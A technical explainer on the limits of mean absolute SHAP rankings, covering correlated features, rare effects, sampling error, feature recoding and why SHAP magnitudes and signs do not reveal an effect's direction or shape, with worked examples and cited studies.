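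A feature's rank can also depend on whether SHAP values are computed for log odds or probabilities. The conversion from log odds to probability is nonlinear, so adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% only to 2.7%. A feature that acts mainly on rows near 50% can therefore move up the ranking when the analyst switches to probabilities. The switch can also reverse the sign of individual SHAP values.

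Different models of the same data also produce different rankings. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) gives the ten highest scores for each of several models, all in units of the predicted probability of transplantation. In gradient boosting, logistic regression and an ensemble, the top feature scored about twice as high as the next. The scores were more even in a random forest and a neural network. A single decision tree ranked a negative urine haemoglobin test first and had only one kidney-function marker in its top ten. A SHAP ranking describes only the fitted model it was computed from. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning algorithm, which has to be measured by refitting on resampled data, and from its importance in the population that produced the data.

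### Size and frequency

A moderate score can come from small effects in every row or from large effects in a few. Suppose a feature in an additive model with independent features is present in 1% of rows and adds 10 to the prediction there. Its SHAP values are +9.9 in those rows and −0.1 in the rest, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198. Half of this comes from the rows where the feature is absent. A linear feature with slope 1, uniform between −1 and 1, ranks higher with a score of 0.5, although its SHAP values never exceed 1 in magnitude. Ranking by variance reverses the order, as it did for a similar pair of features in the previous section.

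In general, a binary feature with effect $b$ that is present in a proportion $p$ of rows scores $2p(1-p)|b|$. A feature present in 1% of rows would need an effect of about 25 to match the linear feature. A feature present in half the rows would score the same 0.198 with an effect of 0.4.

Users of SHAP have noticed this problem. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning developers about interpretability tools in general in the summer of 2020. Nine had experience with SHAP. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to decide which features to study in depth. Several knew that the ranking had weaknesses. One called it "somewhat arbitrary", and some complained that it neglects rare features that have a large influence when present.

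The researchers then proposed three other summaries of a feature's SHAP values to show beside the mean absolute value. The *range* is the largest value minus the smallest. The *typical range* is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out extreme rows. The *frequency in the top three* is the proportion of rows in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute values. Applied to the example above, with "larger of the two" in place of "top three", they give very different pictures:

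| Summary of the SHAP values | Rare feature | Linear feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.198 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Range | 10 | 2 |
| Typical range | 0 | 1.8 |
| Rows where it has the larger absolute value | 11% | 89% |

The typical range of the rare feature is zero because 99% of its SHAP values are the same. Someone using the typical range to look for rare, strong effects would therefore miss this one, though they would find it using the range.

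Okeson and colleagues found similar disagreements in two real models. One used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value and scored higher than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for fewer people (20% versus 34%). The other model used the NHANES health survey to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range, which suggests that it affected predictions for more people.

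Seven of the ten developers returned for a second interview of about an hour. Three worked with the NHANES model and four with the Adult model. Each first saw a notebook with plots of the individual SHAP values and the usual bar chart of mean absolute values, then a second notebook that added bar charts for the other three summaries. With each notebook, the interviewer asked what the model had learned, how the developer would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would do next to debug it.

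With the first notebook, most participants described the model through three to five highly ranked features. The extra charts made them less sure. One said they no longer knew which chart to trust, and another reported having "broadened my confidence intervals" on each feature's importance. Three participants looked for features that ranked highly in every chart, and five investigated features whose ranks disagreed. One of them traced the high mean absolute value of capital gain to outliers. Another checked the blood pressure feature in the NHANES data and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and probably reflects missing or mistyped values. Participants complained mainly about time and doubted they would compare four charts under deadline pressure.

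The study is good evidence that a single bar chart encourages overconfidence, particularly because the first notebook already contained plots that participants could have learned most of this from. It is weaker evidence that four charts improve understanding, because it had only seven participants, everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, and nobody scored their answers against a known truth.

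### Credit between correlated features

Correlation also complicates the comparison, because the same feature in the same model can score zero or well above zero, depending on how the analyst fills in unknown values. Let $f=x_1$, and let both features be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ to feature 1 and zero to feature 2, which $f$ never uses. Under conditional SHAP, knowing only $x_2$ changes the expected prediction from zero to $0.8x_2$. Feature 2 therefore adds $0.8x_2$ when it comes first and nothing when it comes after feature 1. Averaging the two orders gives feature 2 a SHAP value of $0.4x_2$ and leaves $x_1-0.4x_2$ for feature 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, in general, only the interventional version guarantees zero for a feature that never changes the prediction.

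Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Conditional scores can help an auditor find proxies, but they depend on which columns the analyst counts as players. Suppose $f=x_Ax_B$, where the two features are independent and average zero. Each gets half of $x_Ax_B$, so they tie. If the analyst adds a column C that is an exact copy of B, A's share rises to two thirds, because A adds nothing until B or C is known, and one of them comes before A in two thirds of the orders. B and C get one sixth each. A now scores four times as high as B, although every prediction is unchanged. If B is a protected attribute and C a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same function can reach different results.

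Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it creates unrealistic rows. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a table has a third column equal to $x_1x_2$, and borrowing that column's value from another row breaks the equation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the unrealistic rows that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

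Verdinelli and Wasserman compare Shapley shares of prediction error with *LOCO* (leave out covariates), the increase in error when the best predictor must be built without one feature. LOCO has the same weakness as ablation, the retraining test in the previous section. If the only useful feature appears in several identical columns, they all score zero. Some statisticians had recommended Shapley values to fix this. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that with $d$ identical columns, each gets only $1/d$ of the credit, which is close to zero for large $d$. A feature with no effect can also get credit. Suppose the outcome is the sum of nine features with variance 1, and all nine are identical to a tenth feature that isn't in the sum. The outcome's variance is 81, and the conditional Shapley formula gives every column, including the tenth, 8.1.

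They also question the axioms. Most subsets of features make poor predictors, so it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on its performance in all of them, or why importance should add up when features interact. They would prefer a measure that is zero exactly when the regression function ignores the feature, that doesn't depend on how the feature is correlated with the others, and that equals $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model. Dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict achieves this in linear models. They see a trade-off in nonlinear models, where completely removing the effect of correlation requires estimates in regions with little data.

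For $f=x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, and an outcome equal to $x_1$, the measures give:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| SAGE, interventional | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0 |
| LOCO, divided by unpredictable variance | 1 | 0 |

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, reject the entries of 0.32 for conditional SAGE. Their "minimal axiom" requires that a feature score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends on only one of them, fitted gradient boosting to 10,000 rows, and repeated this 100 times. Conditional SAGE gave the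 irrelevant feature a clearly positive score. In theory, that feature's share is half of 0.6², or 18%.

LOCO and interventional SAGE both satisfy the minimal axiom. The result for SAGE is surprising because many researchers had assumed that a method that ignores correlations when filling in values can't detect whether a feature is redundant given the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that it can, because training the best predictor already excludes redundant features, and interventional SAGE only gives credit for what the predictor uses. Their argument applies to the best possible predictor and excludes features that are exact functions of others. A fitted model may well spread its weight over correlated columns, and interventional scores will then be positive for all of them.

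Reyero Lobo and colleagues don't accept all of Verdinelli and Wasserman's requirements either. In a house-price model, the number of rooms and the surface area share much of their information. This correlation should lower their scores if the goal is to learn what each adds beyond the other, but not if the goal is only to find useful predictors. This seems the right way to settle most of the dispute, and it agrees with Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose.

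### Dropping a feature with a low score

Developers often delete features with low scores. *ITU-DESC* (2026) describes a dementia risk score built from UK Biobank data. Before a stricter selection step, the researchers removed every feature with zero SHAP importance in all five cross-validation folds. This rule is cautious for the boosted trees they used, since an exact zero in every fold usually means that no tree split on the feature. Other analysts also drop features with small but nonzero scores.

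*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that even an interventional score of exactly zero does not justify discarding a feature. In its counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane. The model's output clearly varies with feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. This can happen because interventional SHAP also evaluates the model off the ring, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee et al. used a linear program to choose outputs there that make the contributions cancel.

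Four points are enough to show the mechanism. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

In these rows, $x_1$ is zero whenever $x_2$ isn't, so the prediction always equals $x_1$. For the row (1, 0), the interventional coalition values are:

| Known | Calculation | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 | 0 |
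| $x_1=1$ | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) | −1 |
| $x_2=0$ | ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the expected prediction by 1 when it comes first and raises it by 1 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is zero. Feature 2 gets the whole difference of 1. The signs are reversed for the row (−1, 0), and both SHAP values are zero in the other two rows. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. Yet an analyst could drop feature 2 without losing any information, but would need feature 1 to tell (1, 0) from (−1, 0). This misleading ranking comes from the model's output of −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), neither of which occurs in the data.

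Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears on the *extended support*, which contains every combination of the values that the features take individually. In the example, this is the full grid of nine points. A model ignores a feature on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there. The SHAP value of feature 1 is −2 at (1, 1), so the model depends on feature 1.

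Their practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the table independently, then run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute values as usual. Shuffling spreads the rows over the extended support, and in the example it raises the score of feature 1 from 0 to 0.5. A second theorem shows that if predictions lie between 0 and 1 and a feature scores at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled distribution, the mean squared difference between $f$ and some function that doesn't use the feature is less than $d^2\varepsilon$. For KernelSHAP, the bound has an extra term for estimation error.

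This bound is loose. With 20 features, $d^2$ is 400, and a constant prediction of ½ already has a squared error of at most ¼ relative to $f$, so the theorem is useful only for scores below about 0.0006. The average also runs over the shuffled rows, many of which may be impossible, so the bound doesn't directly limit the error on real rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better methods exist for selecting features. They designed the outputs in their counterexample and don't show how often trained models behave like this.

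Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that contributions can also cancel within a row when the features are independent. Let two independent features each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model predict 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). For the row (1, 1), learning $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction from 1 to 1.5, and learning it second lowers the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0. These changes cancel, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero, although changing $x_1$ to 0 would raise the prediction from 0 to 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction.

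When features are independent, as they are here, cancellation can lower the global score of a feature that $f$ uses but can't reduce it to zero. The data already cover the extended support, so by the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, such a feature can't have a SHAP value of zero everywhere. In this example, $x_1$ has SHAP values of 1 and −1 in the rows where $x_2=0$, and its score is 0.5. Shapley effects avoid cancellation because the contributions they average are never negative. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) warn that a zero Shapley value doesn't prove that a feature contributes nothing, but they know of no evidence that cancellation is common in practice.

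A high score also doesn't prove that a feature is needed. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, two columns are identical and $f=\frac12x_1+\frac12x_2$. Both get the same positive score, but a new model could do without one of them. *MinShap* (2026) addresses redundancy by changing the Shapley formula to take the smallest of a feature's contributions to the coalitions instead of the average. Under a condition that Raskutti and colleagues call null monotonicity, the result is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing once all the other features are included. To check a single feature, an analyst can also retrain the model without it and measure the error on new data.

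### Sampling error and close ranks

Even for a fixed model with exact SHAP values, the scores depend on which rows are in the sample. In a sample of 1,000 rows, the feature present in 1% of rows appears about ten times, and in roughly nine samples out of ten it appears between 5 and 15 times. If the background data stay the same, its score is 0.15 with 5 such rows and 0.25 with 15. By contrast, the linear feature's score of 0.5 has a standard error of only 0.009. The ranks of rare features are therefore less certain as well as lower.

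The kidney study had 817 test cases. In its gradient boosting, logistic regression and ensemble models, the leading feature's confidence interval did not overlap any other feature's. In the random forest and the neural network, the leading features' intervals overlapped. The overlap makes their order doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because the scores come from the same rows and can rise and fall together. An interval for the difference between the two scores would be a better test.

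*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) applies the same logic to uncertainty about the values in a tree's leaves. Comparing two features' separate intervals can mislead, since one feature may reach its lowest score under leaf values that also lower the other's. The paper's method therefore compares each feature with the next one in the ranking under the same leaf values. If every feature scores higher than the next for all plausible leaf values, the whole ranking is stable. Otherwise the analyst can report tiers, such as a group of three leading features in no particular order. The paper leaves a detailed study of this to future work, so it doesn't show how often full rankings are stable.

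A ranking is more uncertain when it is meant to describe the population instead of one fitted model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show that computing mean absolute SHAP from a fitted model gives a biased estimate of the population score, unless the model's error shrinks unrealistically fast as the data grow. Taking absolute values adds another difficulty. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero in every row, estimates that scatter around zero still have a positive mean absolute value, about 0.08 if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. Whitehouse and colleagues correct the bias and replace the sharp corner of the absolute value with a smooth curve, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. Mean squared SHAP has no corner, so the correction works without the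 smoothing.

None of these intervals determines which features to keep. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that if an analyst keeps, say, the top ten, any number of them could be irrelevant, because the cut-off depends on how many features the analyst wants and not on the evidence for each one. They recommend testing whether a feature adds information to the others, and some of these tests control the expected proportion of false discoveries.

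## Why can a magnitude not show direction or shape?

The formula for mean absolute SHAP uses a feature's SHAP values but not the feature's own values. Direction and shape depend on which feature values go with which SHAP values. If a price model adds €20,000 for floor area to half of the apartments and subtracts €20,000 from the other half, the score for floor area is €20,000 whether the large apartments or the small ones get the increase. Interactions and correlations make SHAP values harder to interpret, but this problem occurs even in models where each SHAP value depends on one feature alone.

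### SHAP values in an additive model

A model is *additive* if it is a sum of functions that each take one feature:

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d).$$

The functions $g_j$, the model's components, can have any shape. A linear model is the special case in which they are all straight lines. We can subtract each component's average over the data, so that each averages zero, and add those averages to the constant $c$, which then equals the average prediction.

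Suppose the features are independent. If only the features in $S$ are known, the components of the unknown features average zero, so

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}g_j(x_j).$$

Adding feature $j$ to any coalition changes $v$ by $g_j(x_j)$, whichever features are already in it. Since all of the feature's marginal contributions are equal, so is their average, and the SHAP value is

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j).$$

For a model without interactions, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) writes the SHAP value of feature $j$ as the expected prediction when only that feature is known, minus the average prediction. Exact SHAP values for $d$ features then need about $2d$ expectations instead of $2^d$.

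Interventional SHAP gives the same result when the features are dependent, because it draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this and show that conditional SHAP requires the features to be independent. They also fitted an additive model to a travel dataset and explained it with KernelSHAP. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's stepped curve.

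Conversely, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive. Additive models are thus the most favorable case for SHAP, since plotting a feature's SHAP values against its own values reproduces $g_j$. Many real problems come close to this case. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison on four datasets, additive models predicted fairly well compared with boosted trees and random forests, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether an additive model can match the black box's accuracy on a dataset, in which case SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy there.

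However, passing that test doesn't make the global score any more informative about direction. In an additive model with independent features, the score is

$$I_j=\mathbb{E}\,\lvert g_j(X_j)\rvert,$$

a single number computed from a whole curve. The individual SHAP values, paired with the feature values, contain the curve in full. Averaging their sizes discards the pairing.

### Different curves with the same score

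Let $X$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and consider five possible components for it.

| Component | Prediction as $x$ increases | Change from $x=-0.5$ to $x=0.5$ | Mean absolute SHAP | Variance of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Rises | +1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| $-x$ | Falls | −1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| $2\lvert x\rvert-1$ | Falls until zero, then rises | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| $x+1$ below zero, $x-1$ from zero up | Rises, drops by 2 at zero, rises again | −1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
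| $0.5\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x)$ | Jumps up by 1 at zero | +1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

The first four components all produce SHAP values that are uniform between −1 and 1. This is clear for $x$ and $-x$. For the V-shaped component, $\lvert x\rvert$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so $2\lvert x\rvert - 1$ is uniform between −1 and 1. For the broken line, negative $x$ gives the values from 0 to 1, and positive $x$ gives those from −1 to 0.

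Because their SHAP values have the same distribution, the four components have the same histogram, mean absolute value, variance and quantiles. They also match on the three extra summaries that Okeson and colleagues proposed. The range is 2, the typical range is 1.8, and, if the features are independent, the frequency in the top three is the same. None of these summaries shows that raising the feature from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the prediction by 1 in the first model, lowers it by 1 in the second and fourth, and leaves it unchanged in the third.

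The step function in the last row has the same mean absolute SHAP as the other four, but its variance is 1/4, so an analyst who reports both numbers can tell it apart from them. However, the falling step $-0.5\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x)$ also has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.5 and a variance of 1/4. So does a component that first falls and then rises, with a value of 0.5 in the outer half of the interval and −0.5 in the middle half.

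Adding more summaries narrows the possibilities further. All the quantiles together determine how often each contribution occurs, which gives some information about shape. For example, if a feature has only two distinct SHAP values in an additive model, its component has two levels. But the quantiles don't show where on the feature's axis the component switches between them, how many times it switches, or which level comes first.

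In the bike-rental model from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the contribution of temperature, the top-ranked feature, increases up to about 25 °C and then decreases. A model in which rentals kept rising with temperature could have given temperature the same score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a quadratic component in *φ-Table* to prove that a feature can rank first even when the best straight line through the predictions is flat.

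A feature's importance score also doesn't show whether the direction of its effect depends on another feature. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The models $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both give each feature SHAP values of 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so the scores are equal. Yet the prediction always rises with $x_1$ in the first model, while in the second it rises when $x_2=1$ and falls when $x_2=-1$.

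### Relabelling a feature

The equal scores in the table follow from a general property. Suppose we replace feature $x_j$ with $z_j=h(x_j)$, where $h$ is invertible, and have the model convert $z_j$ back to $x_j$ before applying $f$. Covert and colleagues note that this leaves every SAGE value unchanged. In their example, a model that takes gene counts has the same SAGE values as one that takes the logarithms of the counts and undoes the logarithm. The property holds for conditional and interventional SAGE values, and for Shapley effects, which are SAGE values for squared error with the model's own output as the outcome.

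The same is true of mean absolute SHAP. Write $f'$ for the adjusted model and $z$ for the relabelled version of a row $x$. In interventional SHAP, the value of a coalition is

$$v'(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f'(z_S,Z_{\bar S})\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=v(S),$$

because $f'$ converts both the row's own values and the borrowed ones back before it makes a prediction. In conditional SHAP, knowing $z_j$ is equivalent to knowing $x_j$, since each determines the other, so the conditional expectations are equal as well. Every coalition keeps its value, and therefore every row keeps its SHAP values. Any summary of those SHAP values is then unchanged too.

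Now let $h(x)=-x$. If the predicted price rises with floor area, it falls with the new column, "minus floor area", but the score is the same. An invertible map can also shuffle the values. Suppose a feature has four equally common levels, coded 1 to 4, which contribute −3, −1, 1 and 3 to the prediction. All 24 ways to assign the codes to the levels give a score of 2. The prediction rises at every step in one arrangement, falls at every step in another, and changes direction at least once in the other 22. With ten levels that make different contributions, 3,628,800 arrangements have the same score, and only two are monotone.

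The calculation also applies to two different models of the same, unaltered column, so the identical scores are not just a result of renaming values, as when floor area becomes "minus floor area". If the four levels are equally common and independent of the other features, shuffling their codes leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. We can then apply both $f$ and $f'$ to the original table. They make different predictions for the same row, but their scores are identical.

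This also works for continuous features. Exchanging the 10th percentile of a feature with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on reverses every curve without changing the feature's distribution. In the table of components, $-x$ and the broken line come from $x$ by rearrangements of this kind. The V-shaped component isn't an invertible rearrangement, because it has the same value at −0.5 and 0.5. But we don't need invertibility to compare two models on one column, as long as the rearranged feature has the same distribution as the original and the features are independent. The model may contain interactions.

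SAGE is a partial exception, because it also uses the true outcomes. The relabelling argument keeps each row's outcome, but if we instead reverse the model and leave the data unchanged, the SAGE value does change. Suppose the outcome equals $x$, with $X$ uniform between −1 and 1 and squared error as the loss. The model $f=x$ has a SAGE value of 1/3, while $f=-x$ has a SAGE value of −1, because it moves every prediction away from the truth. However, $f=x$ also gets −1 if the outcome is $-x$, so the score still doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls with $x$.

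The Shapley division of $R^2$ is an exception for a different reason. A refitted linear regression can compensate for only some changes to a predictor's axis. If we reverse the predictor or change its units, the coefficient adjusts and the shares stay the same. If we shuffle its values or take logarithms, the regression generally can't compensate, so the shares change. A large share is therefore evidence of a straight-line relation, but the line could slope either up or down.

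### Recoding that merges values

The invariance fails when a new coding gives several old values the same label. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this with census data and XGBoost models in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. In one experiment, they kept the model fixed, divided age into 12 equal-width intervals, and replaced each person's age with the median age in the interval. For one person whose predicted income was low, the size of age's SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth among that person's features. In some cases, age moved by up to 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such steps to make discrimination harder to detect.

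*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that binning also changes the row the model receives. A 43-year-old whose interval has a median of 45 gets the prediction for a 45-year-old, so part of the difference in SHAP values may come from changing the input rather than from describing the same input differently. The paper tested this by binning age in a different census dataset for a fixed random forest, and the importance rankings barely changed. The two results are compatible, because a few people's rankings can change a lot while most stay nearly the same, and the datasets and models also differed.

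Binning can change a score, but it doesn't help recover direction, because the binned column still has a reversed version that produces the same SHAP values.

### Averaging the signed values

Averaging the signed SHAP values does not show a feature's direction either. The average is zero whether the feature raises or lowers predictions.

For conditional SHAP, the value of a coalition is the expected prediction given the features it contains. Averaged over all rows, this is simply the average prediction:

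$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This holds for every coalition, so a feature's marginal contribution to each one averages zero, and so does its SHAP value. Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Shapley Network*, use this fact to monitor the training of a neural network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. As training converges, the average of the summed Shapley values should approach zero.

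When the features are independent, the two kinds of SHAP give the same values, so interventional SHAP values also average zero. In the loan model from the first section, for example, gender's SHAP values are +0.276 for men with good credit, +0.107 for men with bad credit, −0.276 for women with good credit, and −0.107 for women with bad credit. These values average zero because the four groups are equally common, even though being a man raises the predicted probability whatever the applicant's credit.

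For interventional SHAP, each feature's values average to zero even if the features are not independent, provided the rows being explained are also the background rows. Take two rows, A and B. To explain A against B, we start with B's values and switch the features to A's values one at a time. To explain B against A, we can switch them back in the opposite order, passing through the same mixed rows in reverse. Each feature's contribution then has the same size and the opposite sign. Averaged over all orders, every SHAP value of A against B is therefore the negative of the corresponding value of B against A, so the values cancel when averaged over all pairs of rows.

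The average SHAP value can differ from zero if the analyst explains one group of rows against another, but it still doesn't identify the direction of the effect. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 2, and the feature's mean is 0.3 lower in the explained group than in the background. The SHAP values average −0.6. They also average −0.6 if the slope is −2 and the mean is 0.3 higher. To find the direction, the analyst has to know how the groups differ on the feature.

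An approximation can also produce a nonzero average. The tree used to illustrate path-dependent TreeSHAP predicts 10 for people under 40, 50 for older people with low incomes and 20 for older people with high incomes. If half of the younger people have low incomes, the path-dependent values average −0.9 for age and +0.9 for income. Both signs are opposite to the direction of the effect, because the tree's predictions rise with age and never rise with income.

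Other summaries of the signs have the same problem. The first four components in the earlier table each have a median SHAP value of zero and positive values in half the rows.

### When other information restores direction or shape

The score loses the least information when the model is linear, where it equals the size of the feature's slope times the feature's average distance from its mean. Suppose floor area has a score of €30,000 in a linear price model, and apartments differ from the average size by 15 square metres on average. The slope is then either plus or minus €2,000 per square metre. If the reader also knows that the slope is positive, the score determines the whole line. The same reasoning works for logistic regression when the SHAP values are in log odds. The direction also carries over to probabilities, because a probability always rises with its log odds.

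Anyone with the fitted coefficients can read the direction from them without SHAP. The calculation is more useful to someone who has only a published ranking and a list of signs.

It also requires interventional SHAP. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the conditional SHAP values of a linear model contain additional terms from the other features. Suppose $f=x_1-0.5x_2$, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The conditional SHAP value of feature 2 is then $0.2x_1-0.1x_2$. Its average absolute value is about 0.11, and dividing this by the feature's average distance from its mean gives a slope of 0.13 instead of 0.5. The sign can also be misleading. The coefficient of feature 2 is negative, but its conditional SHAP value rises with $x_2$ on average because rows with high $x_2$ tend to have high $x_1$.

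A binary feature's effect has no shape, so the score omits only its direction. In an additive model with independent features, we can calculate the size of the effect $b$ from the score using the previous section's formula, $2p(1-p)\lvert b\rvert$. If 20% of patients smoke and smoking has a score of 0.8, the effect is either +2.5 or −2.5. One more fact about the model, such as its predictions for the same patient with and without smoking, is enough to determine the sign.

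For other features, the analyst can fix the direction before training. XGBoost and similar programs accept a *monotonicity constraint*, which requires that the prediction never fall, or never rise, as a given feature increases. A lender might require that predicted default risk never fall as debt rises. With this constraint, a positive interventional score for debt indicates that the model uses debt and that more debt never lowers anyone's predicted risk.

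Constraining the effect to be increasing doesn't determine its shape. If the feature $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the curves $x$ and $0.5\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x)$ both have a score of 0.5, but the first rises steadily and the second jumps at 0. With the full list of SHAP values, we could recover the increasing curve of an additive model even without knowing which row each value came from, because the lowest SHAP value must belong to the lowest feature value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. If the SHAP values are also uniform between −1 and 1, the only increasing curve that fits is $x$. Interactions can make this matching fail, because a row with a higher feature value may have a lower SHAP value on account of its other features.

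The constraint helps because it is a fact about the fitted model, and a belief about the world isn't an adequate substitute. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, a patient's predicted risk of heart disease falls as age increases and all other features stay fixed. Most doctors would expect the risk to increase with age, and might assume that a high score for age means the model's predictions do the same.

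## Does the sign of a Shapley value show the direction of an effect?

Individual SHAP values keep the sign that the global score discards, but this sign doesn't show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a linear price model has a slope of €2,000 per square metre, and the average apartment has 70 square metres. An apartment of 50 square metres then gets a SHAP value of −€40,000 for floor area. The value is negative because the small floor area lowers the prediction relative to the average. Ten extra square metres would still raise the predicted price by €20,000.

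A SHAP value compares a row with the rest of the data, whereas the direction of an effect depends on how that row's prediction would change if the feature changed. In a linear model, an analyst can infer the direction by checking whether the feature is above or below its mean. A positive SHAP value above the mean, or a negative one below it, indicates that the prediction rises with the feature. This rule can fail when the effect is curved. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average prediction is 1/3. At $x=0.5$, the SHAP value is $1/4-1/3=-1/12$, even though $x$ is above its mean of 0 and the prediction rises with $x$.

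| $x$ | SHAP value | Slope of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +0.48 | −1.8 |
| −0.3 | −0.24 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.24 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | +1.8 |

The rows at $x = -0.3$ and $x = 0.3$ have the same SHAP value but opposite slopes. Over the whole interval, the sign of the SHAP value matches the sign of the slope in exactly half of the rows. The rule for linear models gives the right direction only in the 42% of rows where $x$ is more than 0.577 from zero.

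### Monotone models

SHAP values are a more reliable guide to direction when the model is monotone. If the prediction never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in a row never lowers its interventional SHAP value, provided the other features and the background data stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property *demand monotonicity*, a term from the economics of cost sharing, where someone who demands more of a service should not pay less. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give credit scoring as an example of where a model should be monotone, since the predicted probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments.

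To prove the property, compare a row $x$ with a copy $x^*$ in which feature $j$ is higher by $c$. For a coalition $S$ without $j$, $v(S)$ is the same for both rows, because it doesn't use the row's value of $j$. Only $v(S\cup\{j\})$ differs, so

$$\phi_j(x^*)-\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_j+c,\,x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})-f(x_j,\,x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

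Each bracket is the effect of raising feature $j$ in a row that takes some of its other values from $x$ and the rest from the background data. If $f$ never falls as $j$ rises, no bracket is negative. The weights are positive, so the sum can't be negative. Chen (2023) gives this proof for a single background row in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, and the result still holds after averaging over many background rows.

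Not all attribution methods have this property. Chen's counterexample is for Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline row to the explained row. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both features, and let $x_2=1$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its Integrated Gradients value falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

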